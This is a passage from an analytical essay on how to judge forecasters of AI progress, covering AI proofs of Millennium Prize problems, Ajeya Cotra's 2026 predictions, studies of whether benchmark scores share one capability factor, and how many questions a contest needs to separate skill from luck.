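It is more useful to compare what forecasters believed before September with what they believed in November. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has become strong enough to have a 50% chance of solving any particular Millennium problem within the year. Otherwise, the chance is 2%. The forecaster therefore gives the first problem a 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 6.8%, chance of being solved. Once it is solved, the probability that AI is strong rises to 0.05/0.068, or 74%, and the probability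 for a second problem rises to about 37%. If the second problem is also solved, the two log scores are −2.7 and −1.0. Someone who learned nothing from the first proof would score −2.7 both times. Everyone who started out sceptical scores badly on the first proof, but only those who didn't change their minds take another large loss on the second.

Many forecasters apparently hadn't changed their minds enough. In November 2025, a small Metaculus crowd had forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. The forecasts Mowshowitz shows were for the 2040s in July 2026 and still for around 2035 just before the announcement. By then OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes, and in September Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, had reported that a further solution might be near. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts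 up to date, so active forecasters probably expected a proof before 2035, though he doubts they expected one close to 2026.

The AI model Claude did worse when the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it to estimate the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. But even a median forecast of 2035, with the probability spread evenly over the years until then, implies a 0.6% to 0.7% chance in each 40-day period, which is above that limit. Claude later said its largest error was not considering why somebody would ask. A strangely specific question can be a hint that the event has already happened.

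Prices on a third problem suggest that traders treated the Riemann proof as fresh news. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Until the week of the Riemann announcement, traders on real-money markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 at about 5%. Afterwards they put it at more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction. Traders had barely reacted to the previous Millennium proof, and it's hard to see how both responses could be right.

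### A surprise confined to mathematics

Three weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof, Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would do in 2026. In each of five areas, she had chosen one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Area | Task given about 80% | Task given about 20% |
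|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: on track | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done, but possible by December |
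| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

AI progress was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. If a general acceleration explained her errors, AI systems should have begun to complete the harder tasks in several areas. They had completed only the mathematical one, and even that is debatable, since they had proved the theorems but might not have been able to write them up well enough for a journal.

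Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by December, and by mid-August it had managed three or four. They also implied one success among the five harder tasks, and there was one. The scoring therefore isn't evidence that she forecast badly. The sample is tiny, she relied heavily on two AI models to judge it, and she thinks that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Her list does show where the unexpected progress was, and she would have looked much further off in a contest with only mathematics questions.

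The same summer's results decided a bet made in March 2025. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had wagered $750 against $250 from the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Litt would lose if, by 2030, AI could independently produce number theory papers that he considered as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The bet favoured him if the chance of that happening was below 25%.

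He conceded in August 2026, less than eighteen months later, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports. On 1 August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten open problems. He judged that no AI had yet met the terms of the bet, but he expected one to very soon. Cotra had started to reconsider her prediction about papers during the same run of new theorems, so her revision and his concession are closer to one observation than two.

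Litt had expected that an AI that could write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, he found that the models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics while still lacking many of the skills people use. They made up for this with abilities no person has, such as knowing nearly all of the literature. He had known about that advantage when he made the bet, but had assumed the missing skills would matter more.

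## Do AI benchmarks rise together?

The effective number of questions in a contest depends on how strongly forecasters' errors are correlated across questions. Most available research instead measures the correlation between AI models' scores on different benchmarks. That correlation is high, but it can be a poor guide to the correlation between forecasting errors.

### A single component in many scores

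Researchers usually use principal component analysis to test whether benchmarks rise together. On a chart of MATH scores against MMLU scores, each model is a point. If the two scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a model's position along the cloud is enough to estimate both scores. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. For benchmarks, it usually amounts to a weighted average of the scores. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining spread. The same method works with ten or forty benchmarks.

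Researchers then report the share of the total variance that the first component captures. If *K* benchmarks have equal variance and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in their standardized scores. That share would still be 50% for two unrelated benchmarks, but only 8% for twelve. A high share therefore means less when it comes from a few benchmarks.

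*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected scores for 77 language models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8k. The models came from 21 families, each made up of similarly built models of different sizes. In a principal component analysis of the scores, the first component was roughly an average of all the scores and captured nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three captured about 97% of the variance.

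Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted only to weaker models. But a strong common component was likely in their sample, because it included both very small models and much larger ones, and much larger models tend to do better on almost any test.

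### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI went further and put models and benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>b</sub> sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only a few benchmarks, but the formula can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

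Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 on that scale and a slope of 0.15. A model with an index of 154 would score 29%, and one with 169 would score 79%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 130, the same two models would score 97% and almost 100%. The same general improvement can therefore produce a large gain on one benchmark and very little on another.

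One number per model fits the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' benchmark scores vary beyond differences in general capability. It uses only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component, general capability, captures about half of the variance. The second is only borderline significant, but it has a clear pattern. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and completing office tasks, and relatively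 weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

### Newer studies and the effect of release dates

Three studies from 2026 again found one dominant component. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. Both took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so their data partly overlap. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used published scores on five benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU.

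| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance captured by the leading component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |

Krakauer also split the models by period. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last period contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of around 60%, so the drop may not mean that abilities have become less correlated. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second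 factor.

Release dates complicate all of these figures. A model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank the same way on almost any test, so a sample that covers many years produces high correlations even if models from the same year have very different strengths. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true effect of release dates could be large or zero.

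Zhu also tested whether scores on some benchmarks can predict scores on another, using four benchmarks that imitate paid work as targets. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the target, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors may therefore improve the prediction slightly, but while the improvement was clear in the linear models that fitted best, it reversed in models based on decision trees.

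### Why correlated scores need not mean correlated errors

A forecaster answering questions about next December expects better models by then, and so expects most benchmark scores to rise. If the forecaster predicts the size of that rise correctly, the rise causes no errors, however closely the scores move together. A shared rise can make several forecasts wrong at once only if it is larger or smaller than expected.

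To put this in symbols, let *G* be the general ability of the best model at the deadline and *Ĝ* the ability that the forecaster expected. The error on benchmark *b* is then roughly

$$\text{error}_b = \lambda_b\,(G-\hat{G}) + u_b$$

where λ<sub>b</sub> is the number of percentage points that a unit of ability adds on that benchmark. The last term covers everything particular to the benchmark, such as a flaw in the test, or a laboratory that never reports its result.

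Suppose each unit of general ability adds two percentage points to every benchmark score, and the effects of causes particular to each benchmark have a standard deviation of six points. The correlation between scores then depends on how much general ability varies, or on how uncertain the forecaster is about it.

| What is being correlated | Standard deviation of ability, or of the error about it | Correlation | Effective number of ten questions |
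|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of past models | 10 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Errors of someone unsure about the pace of progress | 3 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Errors of someone who judges the pace well | 1 | 0.10 | 5.3 |

With the correlation between scores in the formula, ten questions would count as barely more than one. But for the forecaster in the last row, ten questions about the same benchmarks count as more than five.

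The same Claude model set the records on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and Cybench, which tests hacking. Yet the median forecast in the 2025 AI Digest survey was too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench. Respondents had expected the improvement in coding, and some had expected too much, but they hadn't allowed for a similar improvement in hacking.

A mistaken belief about how companies behave can also lead to correlated errors, even on questions that don't depend on the same AI ability. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, and the same belief may have lowered forecasts on whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI thinks the belief explains only a small part of the error on the OpenAI question,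 and that respondents mainly underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert.

### What it would take to measure the errors

A single survey, even one with 421 respondents, can show whether people who gave high forecasts on one benchmark also gave high forecasts on another. It provides little evidence about whether results on different benchmarks tend to beat or miss forecasts together. All respondents face the same result on each benchmark, so subtracting it from their forecasts leaves the correlation between those forecasts unchanged.

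The direct way to test this would be to run many forecasting rounds with the same kinds of question and the same time to the deadline. Organisers would divide each error by the width of the forecast, so that a ten-point miss counted for more when the forecast was narrow, then measure how these scaled errors correlate between benchmarks across rounds. That would take a long time. If ten yearly rounds gave a correlation of 0.5 between two benchmarks, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. With fifty rounds, it would still run from about 0.3 to 0.7.

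Forecast histories might provide an answer sooner. A forecast's initial error equals the sum of its later revisions, if forecasters keep updating until the result is known. Good forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, so revisions in different weeks should be uncorrelated. The covariance between the errors on two questions then equals the sum of the covariances between their revisions in the same week. Two year-long questions would provide 52 observations instead of one, though a few weeks with major releases would dominate the total. The method would fail on platforms where many people leave old forecasts in place.

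Nobody seems to have published either calculation for AI benchmarks. The surveys before and after OpenAI announced o3 come close, since forecasts rose on several benchmarks at once. But they cover only one revision, and the people surveyed afterward were not the same as those surveyed before.

Researchers can also test a mechanical forecaster on old data. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their index from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year. They attribute this to the rapid adoption of reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rise since then at 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Forecasts based on the old trend for a set of unsaturated benchmarks would all have started with the same error. Converting such a trend into benchmark forecasts at many past dates would provide an estimate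 of *r* for a formula, not for people, who may know about a new method before it appears in the trend.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In one of Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026, the common source is explicit. She forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the top score on Epoch AI's index would be 169 at the end of the year. The leading model scored 154 when she wrote, so she was essentially extending the recent trend by one year.

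She then derived her benchmark forecasts from the index. An index value of 169 seemed to correspond to about 85% on the main FrontierMath problems, which she lowered to 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark. She used the score the index implied, without adjustment, for FrontierMath's hardest tier and for every other benchmark in the index where scores still had plenty of room to rise.

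The index covered 37 benchmarks at the time. A contest that scored her on ten of them would mostly be scoring her forecast of 169 for the index ten times. For example, if two hypothetical benchmarks had difficulties of 160 and 170 and slopes of 0.15, and the index ended at 164 instead of 169, her forecasts would be about 15 points too high on the first and 17 on the second. If the index did end at 169, both forecasts would look excellent. Either way, the leaderboard would show two results that came from one judgement about the pace of progress.

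Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, contains a little more information. Epoch AI estimated that five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 15 points would mean three doublings, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours. Her median was 24 hours, or 2.3 doublings, so she must have considered something besides the index. Both forecasts would still probably be wrong if general progress stopped.

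Results so far suggest that the conversion from index to benchmark scores can be wrong independently of the index forecast. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported an index of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, eight points below Cotra's forecast for December. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the same model 87% on the main FrontierMath problems, above the 80% Cotra forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI had just released a second version of the benchmark (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If the two versions are at all similar, though, she was too cautious about FrontierMath even while the index was still below her forecast.

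A later model shows the same thing without that problem. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166. Its index on mathematics benchmarks alone is 170, meaning that it does as well on them as one would expect from a model with an overall index of 170. Forecasts of its mathematics scores from its overall index would have been four points too low, which is about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. On software engineering its index is 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although the Claude model is two points behind overall.

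### Where abilities come apart

Epoch AI's analysis of the second component offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In what it calls a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

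Forecast errors would differ between the deep and contingent worlds. In the deep world, an unexpected breakthrough raises the results of many questions at once. In the contingent world, a company can make a breakthrough in mathematics without its agents getting better at booking a flight, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about one and right about the other. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

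More evidence comes from two benchmarks on which visual perception caused most of the models' errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all 18, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports 8,573 failures on tasks that people solve by intuition. About 53% came from misreading something visible in the image and 5% from abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the image did not show.

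A change in how models rank is better evidence that a benchmark is independent than a low score is. Vision tests could simply be harder, in which case Epoch AI's formula would give them a higher difficulty and their scores would still rise along with those on other benchmarks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max beat it on others, including colour perception. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that several Claude models did worse than their index predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

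These differences may be larger than the main studies suggest, because those studies include few visual tests. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had a score on it. A sample made up mostly of text, mathematics and code tests will tend to make AI ability look like a single trait. The Hypermind contest was broader, and its record on adversarial CIFAR-10 barely improved in the year that MATH and MMLU scores rose sharply.

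Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. So someone who failed to foresee reasoning models, and therefore forecast too low on mathematics and programming, could still have been about right on a test of counting objects in pictures. Before *HumanSightBench* was updated for GPT-6 Astra, 62% of its counting questions had not been solved by any of the eight models in three attempts each.

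Paid work may be another partial exception. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster who predicted the index correctly could still have been far too optimistic about whether AI could do those jobs.

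## How much the episodes reveal about forecasting skill

When two people forecast the same question, a surprising outcome affects the gap between their scores unless they made the same forecast. The person whose forecast was closer benefits, and in AI contests that is often the same person on many questions.

### Why a shared surprise does not cancel

Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast a benchmark score with a bell curve, and both curves have the same standard deviation *s*. Ann's curve has its centre at *a* and Ben's at *b*. If the result is *y*, Ann's log score minus Ben's is

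$$\frac{(y-b)^2-(y-a)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{(a-b)\left(y-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)}{s^2}$$

The *y*² terms cancel, but a term in *y* remains. If Ann's forecast is higher than Ben's, she wins whenever the result is above the midpoint of the two centres. The more they disagree, the more each extra point in the result improves her score relative to his.

Suppose Ann forecasts 60% on each of four benchmarks, Ben forecasts 50%, and *s* is 10 points. If all four results come in at 45%, Ben wins each question by 10 × 10/100 = 1, or 4 in total. But if a laboratory releases one new model just before the deadline and it raises every result to 65%, Ann wins each question by 1, so the release moves the total by 8 in her favour. She didn't need to know about the release or anything particular about the four benchmarks.

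The release would have made no difference to the comparison if Ann had been ten points higher than Ben on two benchmarks and ten points lower on the other two. In general, a release that adds *L* points to every result changes Ann's lead by

$$\frac{L}{s^2}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)$$

and the positive and negative differences in the sum offset each other. Organisers therefore learn more from comparing people who disagree in both directions. Such pairs may be uncommon on AI questions. Epoch AI found that respondents to the 2025 survey who expected AI to outperform people by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than everyone else.

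If the two curves have different widths, a *y*² term also remains. A result far enough from both centres then favours the wider curve, even if that curve's centre was further away.

### The tournament's four AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's results from the 2022 tournament show how much the treatment of shared events can matter. The AI experts gave more probability than the superforecasters to what happened on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad gold. If the four outcomes were independent, one could multiply each group's probabilities and divide:

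$$\frac{0.214\times0.25\times0.435\times0.086}{0.093\times0.072\times0.201\times0.023}\approx 65$$

The evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally beforehand would now be 98% confident that the experts had the better forecast.

At the other extreme, the outcomes could be as positively dependent as possible. The chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, Olympiad gold, and it equals that chance if AI wins gold only in futures where it also reaches the three benchmark scores. The joint probability would then be 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1, and the same person would be 79% confident in the experts. The three benchmark results would add no evidence beyond the Olympiad result.

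An intermediate case treats the three benchmarks as one outcome and the medal as a separate one. The lowest benchmark probabilities are 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters, and the medal probabilities are 8.6% and 2.3%, so the ratio is (0.214 × 0.086)/(0.072 × 0.023), or about 11 to 1. This is probably closer to the truth than either extreme. The benchmarks weren't perfectly correlated, which would raise the ratio, and the medal wasn't fully independent of them, which would lower it.

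All of these ratios assume that the two groups saw the outcomes as linked in the same way, but neither group gave a joint forecast that could confirm this. If the experts had treated the four outcomes as independent and the superforecasters had treated them as fully linked, the joint probabilities would be 0.2% and 2.3% respectively, and the evidence would favour the superforecasters by 11 to 1. With the assumptions swapped, it would favour the experts by about 2,800 to 1.

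Disagreement within a group also creates dependence between outcomes in its combined forecast, even if each member thinks the outcomes are independent. Suppose one of two forecasters gives each of four outcomes a 40% chance and the other gives each 2%. Their average is 21% on every question, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.19%. But if each forecaster first multiplies their own four probabilities, the average of the two results is 1.3%, nearly seven times as much, because the optimist thinks all four outcomes are far more likely to happen together. During the tournament, the experts' forecasts for one AI date spread apart while the superforecasters' moved closer together. If the same happened on these four questions, multiplying averages understates the experts' joint probability by more than the superforecasters', and the experts' lead was somewhat larger than the calculation suggests.

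### Better judgement about AI, or more optimism

The eight percentages are also weak evidence of what the experts knew. Suppose each is the probability that a bell-curve forecast gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. The MATH result was then 1.32 standard deviations above the centre of the superforecasters' curve and 0.79 above the centre of the experts'. Shifting all the superforecasters' curves up by 0.65 standard deviations nearly reproduces all four of the experts' percentages.

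| Question | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, moved up by 0.65 | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 25% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 21% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 9% | 8.6% |

A single fitted number reproduces the experts' advantage to within about four points on every question, and there is little sign that the experts knew which benchmarks would rise most. They seem to have applied one opinion to all four questions, that AI would advance faster than the superforecasters thought. That opinion was right, but their answers would look the same whether they had reached it by studying language models closely or by expecting every technology to move fast.

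There is a decent case that generalists misjudged AI. The superforecasters' predictions were still too low months after Minerva, and Hypermind's crowd forecasts for MMLU were too low two years in a row, the second time despite Steinhardt's public warning. He wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that superforecasters seemed to do worse on AI benchmarks than on other subjects.

Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. Steinhardt helped create MATH and still thought the Hypermind crowd's first forecasts for it were too high. In *AI forecasting one year in*, he took this as a sign that the crowd did not lack any obvious specialist skill. The researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 expected several of ChatGPT's abilities to take four to ten years, but they arrived a few months later. In 2025, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave nearly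 the same answers about the Millennium problems.

On at least one AI question, superforecasters expected the fastest progress. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those 2024 forecasts by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched them already, so all three groups' predictions look too late, though the superforecasters' prediction was the closest.

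*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that the human standard is a snapshot from July 2024 of people working mostly alone with little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI now forecasts as well as the best human teams, but it matters less for judging the survey, which asked about the 2024 standard.

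If the experts succeeded only because they were optimistic, optimists should do badly where progress is slow, and there is some evidence of this. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Epoch AI considers the respondents to the 2025 survey more optimistic about rapid AI progress than almost anyone else. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the result was about 0.6%. But the same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, so their optimism didn't make every forecast too high.

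A better test would pair a question on which an informed forecaster should be optimistic with one on which they should be pessimistic. The first Hypermind contest happened to include such a pair. Someone who knew the field well could have forecast lower than the crowd on adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress had slowed, and given more weight to a jump on MATH, which few people had tried. The crowd's forecast was too high for adversarial CIFAR-10 and far too low for MATH. With a dozen such pairs, organisers could separate knowledge from optimism fairly well, because a forecaster who only expected faster progress would lose on half of the questions.

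### Who did well from one episode to the next

Counting episodes instead of questions leaves a short list of comparisons.

| Episode | Forecasters compared | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 2022 | Hypermind's crowd and Steinhardt | Hypermind's crowd, though far too low |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind's crowd | Metaculus and Steinhardt |
| The 2022 tournament's benchmark questions | Superforecasters and AI experts | AI experts |
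| o3 and the 2025 survey | People who expected AI to outperform humans by 2030 and people who expected it later | Neither, to any significant extent |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Superforecasters and AI experts | AI experts |
| | Christiano and Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| Millennium proofs, 2026 | Superforecasters and experts | Neither, as their medians were almost equal |

No group of forecasters appears in every row. Superforecasters and experts both made forecasts in three of the episodes, and the experts did better in two. If the groups were equally skilled and each lead were a coin toss, the experts would have a one-in-sixteen chance of leading on all four tournament questions, but a one-in-four chance of leading in both episodes. Even the one-in-four figure overstates the evidence, because the same few people made the forecasts behind both leads in the same months of 2022.

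The winners have no profession in common. Hypermind's paid forecasters beat a professor of machine learning in the first year and lost to the same professor in the second. Most of the winners gave the higher forecasts. That was true of Hypermind's crowd on MATH in 2021, Metaculus in 2022, the tournament's experts and Yudkowsky. In the other two episodes, forecasting higher gave neither side much of an advantage.

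Forecasters who were wrong in different directions provide better evidence about skill. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, although most of her benchmark forecasts, but not the one on FrontierMath, were too high. In 2026 she was too cautious about mathematics and roughly right about logistics and video. That looks more like judgement than a consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism. But her record covers only two years, and nobody has compared her 2026 predictions with a crowd's answers to the same questions.

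Steinhardt's forecasts, by contrast, improved a great deal between 2021 and 2022. In between, he had seen Minerva and spent an hour with his research group working through what might come next. Averaging the two years would misrepresent his accuracy in both.

### Counting the quiet years

People remember Minerva, GPT-4 and the Millennium proofs because something dramatic happened. In any sample of forecasts chosen for dramatic outcomes, whoever gave the higher probabilities will look better, whether or not those probabilities were sensible.

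Suppose that every year for ten years an optimist gives a 30% chance to a breakthrough and a sceptic gives 10%, and that one breakthrough happens. In that year the optimist's log score is higher by ln(0.30/0.10), or 1.10. In each of the other nine years the sceptic's is higher by ln(0.90/0.70), or 0.25, for a total of 2.26. The sceptic finishes the decade ahead by about 1.2, but an article about the breakthrough would report only the year that the optimist won. With these forecasts, the optimist has the higher expected score only if breakthroughs come in more than about 19% of years.

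The same bias can enter a contest's official results. A question about when AI will first do something closes as soon as AI does it, but stays open for years if AI doesn't. The tournament's Olympiad question entered the accuracy analysis in 2025 because two systems had just reached gold. If they had fallen one point short, the question would have stayed open. Analysts could still have scored the forecasts on "no gold by July 2025", but that would have favoured the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave that outcome a 97.7% chance and the other group gave it 91.4%, a ratio of 1.07 to 1. Analysts rarely count such small gains, even though they make up most of the record of forecasters who expect slow progress.

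Organisers' choice of benchmarks works in the same direction. They tend to ask about tests on which current systems do badly, since a question about a benchmark with a score of 98% would be uninteresting. A low record has a lot of room to rise and cannot fall, so surprises on these tests are nearly always upwards.

Forecasts look more balanced across wider collections of questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which analyses them, also cites an earlier review of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. Those 64 questions all resolved before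 Minerva, in a period when fewer results favoured optimists.

Surveys of researchers also contain overestimates. When Alexander reviewed the 2016 survey, he found only one milestone whose result fell outside the researchers' 90% interval. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. Individual predictions can be bolder. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human at anything, possibly in 2025 and otherwise "next year for sure". By early December 2026, the best models still couldn't do the work of Epoch AI's staff to the standard expected of an employee. Someone who predicts a breakthrough "next year" every year will eventually be right, and that one correct forecast will get most of the attention.

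After the first Hypermind results, a reader asked Steinhardt whether it made sense to bet against the market even more aggressively. Someone who had bet on faster progress on every benchmark would have won on MATH and MMLU but lost on adversarial CIFAR-10, the hard version of QuALITY and SWE-bench Verified. Whether they made money overall would have depended mostly on how much they had staked on MATH.

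### How many questions would be enough

Telling good forecasters apart takes many questions, even when no event settles several of them at once. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) works through a simple case with the Brier score. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% scores worse by an average of 0.01 per question than someone who knows the true probability. But on any one question, luck moves the difference by about 0.1. Averaged over 100 questions, the effect of luck shrinks to about 0.01, the same size as the average gap, so the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead. After 400 questions the chance is about 2%.

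MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by an average of 0.002 per match, about a tenth of the margin he suggests as convincing. The runner-up copied probabilities from bookmakers' odds.

The problem is worse in contests with many forecasters. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) examines how reliably a contest identifies its best forecaster, using 57 people's forecasts of 64 matches. If the winner's probabilities had been exactly right, the winner would still have come first in only 28% of simulated contests, and would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of winning. The person who came third would have needed about 1,024.

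Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors that ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The most accurate contestants give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same scores, while a few of the many less accurate ones happen to err toward the actual outcomes. When Aldous made even the best contestants fairly inaccurate, the winner was more likely to come from near the top of the accuracy ranking.

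Significance tests need large samples too. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by a Metaculus employee, adds random noise to a perfect forecaster's probabilities and compares log scores. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a contest of 50 questions, a forecaster whose answers were off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a test would need between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI system is slightly better or worse than the market price. In its simulations, 50 rounds were enough to distinguish the same kind of system from random guessing.

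*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project identified its superforecasters by their rank after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. It recommends a similar procedure to organisers who have the resources, starting with thousands of people and keeping the top 2%. Aldous's result suggests that luck helps some people into such a group, but superforecasters also did well in later seasons, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

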